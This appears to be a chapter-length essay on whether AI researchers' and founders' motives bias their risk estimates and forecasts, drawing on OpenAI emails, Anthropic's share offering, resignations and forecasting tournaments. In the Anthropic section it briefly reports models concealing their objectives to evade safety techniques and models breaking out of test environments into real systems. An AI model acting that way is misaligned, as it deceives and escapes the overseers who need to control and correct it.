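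Armstrong and Sotala also tested the theory that researchers predict AI in about 20 years because they can then claim to be working on something important, and will probably have retired before anyone can show that the prediction was wrong. Of the 62 predictions they labelled as expert, 21 (34%) were for 16 to 25 years ahead, compared with 13 (39%) of the 33 others. They concluded that experts did no better than anyone else.

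That comparison was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had misread a column of their spreadsheet, which recorded how people had reached their predictions, not whether they were experts. Some people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed, and Armstrong then sorted the predictions by occupation:

| Who made the prediction | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
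|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

These percentages are based on very small numbers, but they fit the career theory fairly well, since people working on AGI were twice as likely as other AI researchers to choose a date in the convenient range. Self-selection would explain them just as well, because someone who thinks AGI is 75 years away will probably work on something else.

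The career theory also fits recent forecasts badly. The leaders at the 2026 summit gave a median date of 2033 for AI that could do most of today's jobs, and Jack Clark predicts that AI systems will design their own successors by the end of 2028. Most of these people will still be working when those dates arrive, so they are evidently not choosing dates to avoid embarrassment. They could still be choosing dates that make their current work seem urgent.

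### How AI researchers rate their own papers

Researchers learn within months whether a conference has accepted their paper, so predictions of acceptance are much easier to check. In *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) surveyed people who had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They asked authors for the probability that each paper would be accepted, and told them that the conference had accepted about 21 per cent of submissions over the previous four years.

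The median answer gave the paper a 70 per cent chance of acceptance. The conference accepted 25.8 per cent of all papers that year, and 27 per cent of the answers were about accepted papers, so the respondents' papers weren't unusually good. More than 5 per cent of the answers gave a probability of 100 per cent. Among answers above 35 per cent, the probability an author gave had no connection with the paper's chance of acceptance.

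The authors' forecasts would have been far more accurate if they had repeated the 21 per cent given in the question. Their average Brier score, which measures squared error, was a little over 0.4, while answering 21 per cent every time would have scored about 0.2 (lower is better). They knew that reviewers wouldn't see their answers, so they weren't trying to impress the reviewers.

The authors' errors tend to favor their own papers, as motivated reasoning predicts, but there are innocent explanations. Authors know their own paper's strengths in detail and have read few of the papers it is competing with. Reviewing experience seems to help, since authors whom the conference had invited to review papers made more accurate predictions than those it hadn't. Reviewers may also misjudge quality, but that doesn't excuse the errors, because Rastogi and colleagues asked authors to predict the reviewers'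 decisions rather than judge whether their papers deserved acceptance.

The survey asked authors whether their opinion of their own paper had changed after they saw their first reviews but before the final decisions. Among respondents whose papers were later rejected, at least 30 per cent said their opinion had improved, though some of their reviews may have contained real praise.

Overconfidence about papers also occurs outside AI. In a small survey at an engineering education conference, which Rastogi and colleagues cite, 75 per cent of authors rated their own paper above the reviewers' average.

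The NeurIPS study is better evidence about how researchers judge their own importance than about how they judge the danger. A researcher who overrates their own paper may also overrate how much their safety method will help, or how well their company can control its next model. But overrating a paper gives them no obvious reason to think AI will cause extinction. If anything, someone who overrates their own safety work should be too optimistic about the outcome.

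### Who gains from being right?

In a discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's results, a superforecaster who had taken part in the 2022 tournament but not the later collaboration argued that the two sides' motives are unequal. If the concerned group are right, they are among the most important people in history and part of a story of salvation and damnation, the kind that has always given people a sense of meaning. The superforecasters would lose little by admitting that the risk was 2 or 3 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. The superforecaster concluded that an argument's supporters should worry when capable people with little at stake study it for many hours and remain unconvinced.

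Other participants objected that the organisers had chosen these superforecasters because they were sceptical. The superforecaster replied that the 2022 tournament hadn't selected for scepticism, and that its superforecasters hadn't changed their estimates much either. One of the two domain experts among the sceptics agreed that the result was still informative, since the sceptics could have raised their estimates by a few points and didn't. Another participant noted that superforecasters had earned their reputation on geopolitical questions that resolve within months, and that several members of the concerned group had track records that were as good or better.

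The argument about motives is plausible and fits what members of the community say about their own importance, but it doesn't predict the highest estimates. A person who thinks AI will almost certainly kill everyone, whatever anyone does, has no important role to play. Someone who wanted to feel pivotal would have more reason to believe that the risk was 20 per cent and that good research could halve it. The concerned group's median estimate of 20 to 25 per cent is consistent with that motive, but also with honest uncertainty.

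People who worry about AI risk also have a strong reason to want to be wrong, because if they are right, they and their families are in serious danger. It is hard to know in advance whether the wish to matter or the wish to survive will affect their reasoning more.

Sceptics also have motives that could bias their estimates. It is comforting to believe that the world will carry on as usual. A forecaster with a reputation for sober judgement may not want to endorse something that sounds like science fiction, and raising an estimate from 0.1 to 3 per cent would mean admitting to having been wrong by a factor of about 30. Warning of extinction is also riskier for a forecaster's reputation than dismissing it, because those who warn look more foolish with each uneventful year, while nobody would survive an extinction to criticise those who dismissed it. Hutmacher and colleagues think that motivated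 reasoning is more likely when a belief is central to a person's identity. That could affect both people who see themselves as protecting humanity and people who see themselves as too level-headed to be taken in.

A critic can find a motive to explain any estimate of AI risk, attributing a high one to the forecaster's wish to be important and a low one to a wish to be comfortable. The same motives could explain estimates of the risk from nuclear war or climate change, whatever the real risk was. Because these explanations fit any estimate, they don't help us work out which estimate is right.

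It would be a genetic fallacy to conclude that AI risk is low because safety researchers have a motive to see their work as important. The origin of a belief doesn't show that it is false. If these researchers would report a high risk whatever the evidence, their reports wouldn't help us tell whether the risk is high or low, and we would have to judge it from other evidence.

A test of the importance motive would need an event that changed people's roles without changing the evidence about AI. The collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange in November 2022 nearly met this condition. It shut down the FTX Future Fund, which funded AI safety work, for reasons unrelated to the danger of AI. If the wish to be important raises people's estimates, those who lost their grants and left the field should have become less worried than similar people with other funders. The comparison group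 is necessary because OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month, and many people changed their minds about AI. Leaving the field might also have changed what people read. No known study has made the comparison, but some of those people probably posted their p(doom) on a forum beforehand, and researchers could ask them for a new estimate.

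## Do AI developers reason their way to building what they fear?

An argument with several steps is easier to check for motivated reasoning than a single number such as a p(doom), because we can test each step separately. Several AI companies began with roughly this argument:

1. Somebody will build powerful AI whatever we do.
2. It matters a great deal who builds it first.
3. We would be more careful than the others.
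4. So we should build it.

The conclusion invites ambitious engineers to do something they would probably enjoy anyway, so the premises deserve a close look.

Some of the best evidence comes from the emails of OpenAI's founders. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI with Sam Altman and others in 2015, later sued over its move away from its non-profit origins. Before a jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), the case had made many of the emails public, and OpenAI had published others in its own defence. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them. The early emails date from before OpenAI had anything to sell, so they can't be advertising aimed at customers. But Altman was writing to Musk, a rich man who feared AI and whose support he wanted.

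### Will somebody build it anyway?

On 25 May 2015 Altman told Musk he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it couldn't be stopped, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI". A non-profit would hold the technology for the world, and the staff would get "startup-like compensation if it works".

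The email gives no reason for thinking that AI is unstoppable. Altman may have had good ones, but self-interest can easily bias this judgment, because a person who wants to build AI has little motive to search hard for ways to stop it. Ten years later, Musk used the same premise to explain why he had started his own AI company. He said AI was happening whether he took part or not, and that he would "rather be a participant". He added that even if it turned out badly, he would like to be alive to see it. His explanation depends almost entirely on AI being unstoppable, and hardly at all on being more careful than other developers.

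Successful attempts to stop or slow AI would count against the premise. In June 2026 the White House used national security powers to force two Anthropic models offline worldwide, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. A government can therefore withdraw a finished model, though that is much easier than stopping research in other countries. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development, so they evidently thought a slowdown was possible.

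Anthropic's position is that the industry should slow down together or not at all. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the document the company filed before selling shares to the public, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic won't slow down alone. A company that sincerely believed stopping alone was useless would do the same, but the position also requires little sacrifice from Anthropic until other developers agree to slow down.

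In 2015 the feared rival was Google, which owned DeepMind, and now it is often China. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to Soares and Yudkowsky's book, points out that OpenAI's founders didn't start by talking about China. It is fair to suspect rationalisation when people change their reason but keep their conclusion. But Chinese companies are far stronger competitors than they were in 2015, so some of the change is probably a response to that.

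### Does it matter who is first?

Emails between OpenAI's founders show a real fear that one person could end up controlling AI. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* reports that he worried its head, Demis Hassabis, could create an "AGI dictatorship".

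A year later, Musk's colleagues had the same worry about him. In 2017 OpenAI's founders realised that it would need billions of dollars for computing, and they began negotiating over a company that could raise the money. Musk wanted to run it. In an email quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*, two co-founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, told him that the proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that he had said he didn't want such control, but that the negotiation had shown it was extremely important to him. The longer extract in Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* shows that they shared Musk's fear of Hassabis and had the same fear about Musk.

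Musk, one of their main donors, replied that this was "the final straw". Sutskever and Brockman probably meant what they wrote, since they risked losing his support by sending it. But they also stood to gain from the email, because they were negotiating over their own share of control.

Everyone in these exchanges saw the danger in somebody else's power. Altman's plan of June 2015 would have let five people, including himself and Musk, decide how to use the technology whenever the good of the world wasn't obvious. People can easily move from "a responsible person should be first" to "I should be first" without noticing. A founder who wanted to show that this hadn't happened could accept limits that others enforce. Anthropic has accepted such limits only in part. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of outsiders meant to protect its mission, but Mowshowitz finds that the founders and employees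 together can overrule it.

The premise also depends on a technical question that we can't settle by studying anyone's motives. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligent AI, it makes little difference whether a careful or a careless company builds it first. Being first helps only if the careful company can use its lead to work out how to control the AI. Anthropic is betting that it can, and Soares and Yudkowsky think it can't.

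### Would we be more careful?

Even if every AI company believes it is the most careful, at most one can be right. OpenAI's founders distrusted Google, and Anthropic's founders later left OpenAI partly because they distrusted its approach to safety. Both groups feared a race to build AI, yet they added competitors to it by founding new companies.

An exchange from January 2016 shows how self-interest can enter an honest discussion of safety. Someone whose name is blacked out warned Musk that OpenAI's plan to share its research openly "may increase the risk to the world". Musk forwarded the message, and Sutskever replied within an hour. He partly agreed, writing that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. But he thought sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes", and Musk agreed.

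Two months later Brockman drafted a reply to a fact-checker from *Wired*, who had asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. He wrote that OpenAI would always do whatever was most likely to benefit the world, and that in the short term this meant giving research away. He added that this might change if a technology was dangerous, but he didn't mention recruitment. Both reasons for openness may have been sincere, though the public heard only the one about benefiting the world.

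Anthropic has a longer safety record to judge. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied more capable models to stronger safeguards, and *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* notes that others in the field adopted versions of it. A careful company joining the race would hope for this sort of outcome. But in February 2026, according to The Next Web, Anthropic abandoned a commitment in the policy that was meant to hold regardless of what its rivals did. If a company keeps its safety promises only until they become hard to keep, that counts against its claim to be more careful.

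Anthropic also refused to allow the US government every lawful use of its models, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated it a national security risk. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic will give up revenue for a principle, but it doesn't show whether the company would give up its place in the race to develop AI.

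Anthropic is legally a public benefit corporation, so it must weigh what its shareholders want against a duty to develop AI responsibly and "for the long-term benefit of humanity" (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026). Executives at Anthropic and OpenAI argue that safety and capability go together, because more powerful models mostly follow their users' intentions better and may help make later models safe. This could be true, but companies that sell powerful models also have a strong commercial reason to believe it.

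Some of Anthropic's own disclosures count against it. The company wrote in its filing that its models have gotten better at evading some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". In the summer of 2026, models from both companies broke out of test environments and into real computer systems. Both companies then paused some evaluations, according to PBS.

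### Can a careful company make things worse?

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a new competitor can make the others hurry. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent if a careful company stays out. If it joins, it has a one in three chance of finishing first, and the risk in that case is only 10 per cent. But the extra competition changes the risk when a rival wins to some other figure, r. Joining reduces the total risk only if:

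(1/3 × 10%) + (2/3 × r) < 20%, which means r < 25%

If the added pressure raised the rivals' risk from 20 to 30 per cent, the careful company would make the world more dangerous, despite being twice as safe as the company it might replace. With a smaller safety advantage, it could raise the rivals' risk by less before doing so. If the risk when it wins were 16 per cent, the rivals' risk would have to stay below 22 per cent.

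Nobody knows the value of r. Staff see their own company's precautions every day but rarely see a rival skip a test because of competition from their company. An honest employee could therefore easily count the benefit of joining and miss much of the harm.

Fear of competitors makes this worse. Musk told his co-founders in 2016 that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". That is sensible advice for a start-up, but someone who overestimates their rivals will also overestimate the need to hurry. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to build better AI, and notes that the company claims it will otherwise lose to its rivals. Most of the researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues named AI being used to build better AI as one of the gravest risks.

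### What leaving costs

The first people to join OpenAI mostly weren't there for the money, though it still mattered. In February 2016 Brockman listed the founding team's salary as $275,000, plus a small stake in the start-up fund Y Combinator. One candidate close to accepting an offer earned $800,000 a year at Facebook and was worried about the pay cut. When Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers", he suggested raising everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000, although he thought they were all motivated by the mission.

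The sums are now much larger. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, at $83 each. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that employees held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average of $2.91, and another 1.1 billion in other forms of equity. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) puts the average holding at roughly $44 million across the company's 5,300 employees. The average is misleading, because early staff hold far more than recent ones. Cameron cites an estimate that up to 2,800 people have more than $10 million, so a typical employee may have about that much.

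Equity only partly ties employees to a company. They usually keep their vested shares, meaning those they have worked long enough to own, so a long-serving researcher who quits gives up only what they would have earned later. But Anthropic's staff, apart from the founders, could sell only up to 10 per cent of their stock on the first day, and another 35 per cent after the company reports its 2026 earnings. Most of their wealth therefore depends on the share price for some time, whether they leave or stay, and a frightening public warning could lower that price.

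Once they have sold, the same money makes leaving easier, because someone with $10 million in the bank can afford to resign on principle. So if financial interest has been keeping worried staff in their jobs, or keeping them quiet, resignations and public warnings should become more common as the restrictions end. If little changes, money was probably not the main reason they stayed.

The seven founders each have a stake of about $20 billion and have pledged to give away 80 per cent. The pledge makes simple greed a less likely motive, though each founder would still keep about $4 billion. They also still have an interest in the company's success, because a founder who plans to spend $16 billion on good causes has an unselfish reason to want a high share price. The founder may find that reason harder to distrust than a selfish one.

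### Coxon leaves and Hubinger stays

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had spent three years training models, mostly at OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, and he accused both of "gambling with our lives". Coxon thought OpenAI's staff hadn't grasped what was at stake. Anthropic's staff had, he said, but they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that no rival would be as responsible. He asked researchers whether they should really keep working because "it's happening anyway". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account.

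Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly the next day that "Jacob is correct here", and kept his job after doing so. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that they weren't clearly on track to get one.

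Coxon's choice is good evidence that he was sincere. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested. He still holds OpenAI shares, which would probably lose value if his warning led to strict regulation. He also got attention, with over 150 million views according to Fortune (2026), but he could hardly have counted on that.

His choice is much weaker evidence about whether Anthropic is careless. He had been there for four months and told Axios that he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He worried about what would come next, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also said that what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped people justify pushing ahead. This charge is more modest and more believable than "gambling with our lives".

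Hubinger's decision to stay is harder to interpret, because someone would stay if he thought his work reduced the danger, but also if he wanted to keep his shares. His statements reveal more, because they were awkward for his employer while it prepared to sell shares. The two men seem to agree about the danger and the lack of a plan, but they disagree about whether a worried person does more good inside the company. Outsiders could learn more about that question if people who stay said in advance what would make them leave.

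Safety researchers had argued about this before. In *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, Remmelt Ellen warned that working long hours with people employed by the same company distorts judgement, and that visible safety work helps the company recruit idealists and reassure politicians. One reader replied that if a safety researcher turned down the job, someone less skilled and less worried would take it, and the company would still reassure politicians. The reader added that colleagues' beliefs tend to converge, so a few persuasive worriers can shift a whole organisation. If so, the worriers should also drift towards the company's view.

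The same discussion turned to why nobody at the companies had blown the whistle. A defender of these jobs answered that current models weren't yet dangerous, and that people would give up their jobs and fortunes once someone was really putting the human race at risk. That prediction now looks doubtful, because Hubinger's estimate implies the risk is already serious and nearly everyone who agrees with it has stayed in their job.

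### Advertising, or the opposite?

Many outsiders think AI companies exaggerate the danger to make their products sound powerful. Critics call this "doom marketing", according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). The timing of one Anthropic post fits this view. In June 2026, the company suggested that the world might benefit from a slowdown, if its competitors agreed and someone could enforce it. Anthropic was then worth $965 billion and had filed confidentially to go public a few days earlier. Frightening language can also attract staff. Musk said the "whole point" of OpenAI's 2015 launch announcement was to attract top talent, and a grand mission helps with that.

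Other evidence fits badly with the view that the warnings are advertising. Altman and Musk discussed AI safety privately before OpenAI existed. Coxon had already given up his chance to profit from Anthropic's share price when he issued his warning. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) notes that the risk of ending civilisation is awkward to explain to investors. By September, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, the companies were in "full panic" about public dislike of AI, and politicians of both parties soon took up the warnings. A company that wanted to advertise its power would also surely claim to have that power under control, rather than say "We have no plan".

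The opposite suspicion is that developers understate the danger so that they can keep building. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote after Coxon's resignation that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If that is right, the people who run the companies are more worried than the companies' public tone suggests. Soares and Yudkowsky suspect that people often give a figure like 20 per cent when they can't deny a risk but don't want to cause alarm.

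Marks was giving his own impression, and nobody has published figures to check it. Senior staff usually have the most shares, so if money made people complacent, they should be the least concerned. If his impression is right, they may know more, or they may have joined early because they were already worried.

In their emails from 2015 and 2016, OpenAI's founders wrote far more about recruits, salaries and DeepMind than about extinction, so the emails don't clearly show that they were privately terrified of AI. Shortly before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote publicly that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, which is at least as alarming as anything in his emails to Musk from those years.

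Readers of Anthropic's filing disagree about which suspicion it supports. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, calls the filing's list of risks one of the most extreme in history, and the company does warn of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays the danger down "quite a lot", because it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem. Both can be right, because Mills compares the warnings with those of other companies, while Mowshowitz compares them with what Anthropic's staff seem to believe. We shouldn't rely too heavily on the warnings either way, because investors can sue a company that hides a known risk, so its lawyers tend to list everything.

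The two suspicions are compatible because they can concern different claims. A company gains if people believe its models will be enormously powerful, and also if they believe it can control them. It therefore has a motive to exaggerate the models' power and understate the difficulty of controlling them. On this view, its most believable statements are admissions that it can't control or measure something.

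### Ordinary people in a race

Soares and Yudkowsky think AI companies are on course to kill everyone, but that greed is only a small part of the reason. They think most of the explanation is ordinary human behaviour: people get used to a risk, hope for the best, and care what their friends think.

Soares and Yudkowsky compare AI with bridges. Engineers generally aim to keep a bridge's chance of serious structural failure below 1 in 100,000 over fifty years. Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe from AI at 10 to 25 per cent, which is at least 10,000 times higher. Soares and Yudkowsky think that people who trade such numbers casually at work no longer take in what they mean. The same thing has happened in medicine. For more than two decades from the 1950s, death rates from anaesthesia stayed over 100 times higher than today's, even though researchers were studying the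 problem. Doctors had grown used to the rates, which were good by the standards of health care. Simple monitoring requirements later brought them down.

The comparison with bridges leaves out the founding argument, which is that rivals will build AI anyway. A bridge engineer can prevent the risk by refusing to build, but an AI developer who accepts this argument compares a 10 per cent risk with the risk from those rivals, not with zero. Amodei may be wrong about the rivals, but he could reason this way without being numb to the danger.

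Soares and Yudkowsky also suspect that some developers accept the arguments without feeling them. Before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman joked that AI would probably end the world but that "in the meantime, there will be great companies". The two don't think a man who was picturing his friends' deaths would talk like that. They say that in 2015 anyone who talked as if extinction were a real possibility got puzzled looks, so the people who took the danger most seriously didn't found AI companies. Soares and Yudkowsky knew many of the founders, which makes their account worth hearing, but they call it a guess. Their explanation also assumes that the builders are wrong about the risk.

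Their account fits some people better than others. In 2023 a reporter who visited Anthropic wrote that "dread was a dominant theme" of his conversations there (quoted in Willison, 2023). These people felt the dread and kept working there anyway. If staff simply got used to the danger, the most senior should also be the calmest, but Marks describes the opposite.

Researchers may stay simply because leaving is unpleasant and seems to achieve little. A researcher who quits loses colleagues, interesting work and perhaps millions of dollars, and the company hires someone else. The benefit of a slightly safer world would be spread over eight billion people. Most people wouldn't make that sacrifice for a 1 in 110,000 chance of changing the outcome, even if they sincerely feared it. But if thousands of researchers would leave provided the others did too, each could have an understandable reason for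 staying while together they keep the race going.

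## How have insiders' forecasts turned out?

Insiders' forecasts can be checked against what happened, even though nobody can observe how much the wish to matter affects their judgement. If people who fear AI or build it tend to exaggerate its power, we would expect them to have predicted more progress than has happened. Enough of their forecasts are now past their target dates to test this.

### The 2022 tournament

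The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and existential risk in general. They first made forecasts alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the organisers next merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and everyone argued again before submitting new forecasts.

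Many of the questions were about 2050 or 2100, too far off for the organisers to wait and see who was right. Instead, they offered bonuses to people who wrote persuasive arguments and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts.

The median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk*. For extinction from any cause, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives medians of 6 per cent for experts and 1 per cent for superforecasters.

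The experts weren't a random sample of their fields. About 42 per cent of them had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. The experts also dropped out more often (51 per cent, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters), and those who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas.

People who gave high risk estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war. This counts slightly against the theory that they worry because they want AI in particular to be important, and fits better with a general belief that the world is dangerous.

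I wouldn't lean on the exact percentages.

Members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, than when it asked for percentages. An institute employee expected the format to affect experts and superforecasters less, but the tournament didn't test this.

### How the first forecasts scored

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Four were about AI, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened:

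| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. The four results favour the experts' view of AI progress, with a Bayes factor that may be close to 3. Multiplying the ratios between the columns gives about 65, but this treats the results as independent, and rapid improvement in language models explains all four.

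Experts did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon would be captured, the experts by more. Specialists in both AI and climate technology expected faster progress than superforecasters did, so the AI experts may have done well partly because they were enthusiastic about their own field at a time when it happened to advance quickly.

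Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat simple rules such as assuming nothing would change.

The superforecasters did no better than the specialists on these questions. This matters because their record is the main reason to prefer their low estimate of AI risk.

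The institute also checked whether more accurate forecasters had different views on existential risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If alarm about AI came from generally poor judgement, the alarmed participants should have scored worse, but they scored about as well as the others. An outsider therefore can't use forecasting accuracy to choose between the estimates of 3 per cent and 0.38 per cent.

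The test was weak because many of the questions concerned rare events or things that change slowly. Someone could also forecast hydrogen prices well and still be biased about AI. A commenter on the tournament's announcement noted that some forecasters with outstanding records elsewhere, including a team called Samotsvety, give higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster, but admitted that the sample was tiny and that confirmation bias might have contributed to the observation.

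### Faster than almost everyone expected

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, reviewed a further 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts did better but still underestimated it.

For the most part, only company leaders were too optimistic. Todd thinks their error was small, and that anyone who took "in six months" to mean "in six to 18 months" would have done pretty well. That is generous, since the forecasts could take three times as long as stated to come true, but the error is still smaller than many outsiders would have guessed.

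Todd's own forecasts were also too slow. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026. The best score had reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. He had been unsure whether a recent speed-up would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one.

Most forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would advance in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems in about 2054. These are seven famous problems, each with a $1 million prize. AI seems to have solved one of them, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027.

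One of the most accurate forecasts in Todd's review was *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI automates programming and then becomes superintelligent. The safety insiders who wrote it expect AI to be very dangerous, and they overestimated the speed of progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, calculated that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and later revised this to about 75 per cent. However, *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

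Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* is the closest thing to a test of how well ordinary members of the safety community forecast. It scores forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, three-quarters of whom gave at least a 10 per cent chance that human-level AI would lead to something as bad as extinction. Their median forecasts for five benchmarks were good. Two were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. They expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

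The forecasters overestimated how much other people would share their concern. The median forecaster expected 2 per cent of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6 per cent did. This is only one question, and the percentages are small, but one would expect this kind of mistake from people who spend their days discussing AI with each other.

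These results are evidence against the charge that people who worry about AI exaggerate what it can do. They don't rule it out, because a group that always expects rapid progress will seem accurate in a period of rapid progress, whatever its reasons. In Epoch AI's data, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted 2025 outcomes about as well as people who expected it later.

### The expert panel catches up

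The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the panel's early forecasts fell far short of company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

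The panel has since raised its expectations. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a survey run from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Participants predicted the longest software task that AI could complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The starting figure was 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported that a model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

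Superforecasters have raised their forecasts of AI's impact more than experts have. On a ten-point scale of how much AI will have changed society by 2040, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, while the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89, halving the gap. Superforecasters now expect AI to manage eight-hour tasks in 2028, two years earlier than experts do. Months of argument in 2022 barely changed anyone's mind about risk. Watching AI improve seems to have changed minds more, at least about what AI will be able to do.

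### Failed predictions

Insiders have also made some badly wrong predictions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions and had graded five by September 2026. Only one of the five, that AI would win gold at the mathematics olympiad, had come true. The other four were wrong. Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, Dario Amodei that AI would write 90 per cent of code by 2025, Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

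All four expected too much too soon, which seems to contradict Todd. But the website deliberately picks the loudest predictions, and it gives no credit to those that come true a year late. Some of its verdicts are also debatable. For example, Lifland and Kokotajlo made a prediction similar to Altman's, that AI systems would work more like employees in 2025, and later judged it "fairly accurate".

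Hinton's mistake about radiologists is more instructive because he is one of the most respected people warning about AI. *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026), an article on the conservative website Townhall, reports that he has since admitted it. AI has made radiologists more productive without replacing them. Hinton misjudged how hospitals would use the technology, and predicting that takes a different skill from predicting how quickly the technology will improve.

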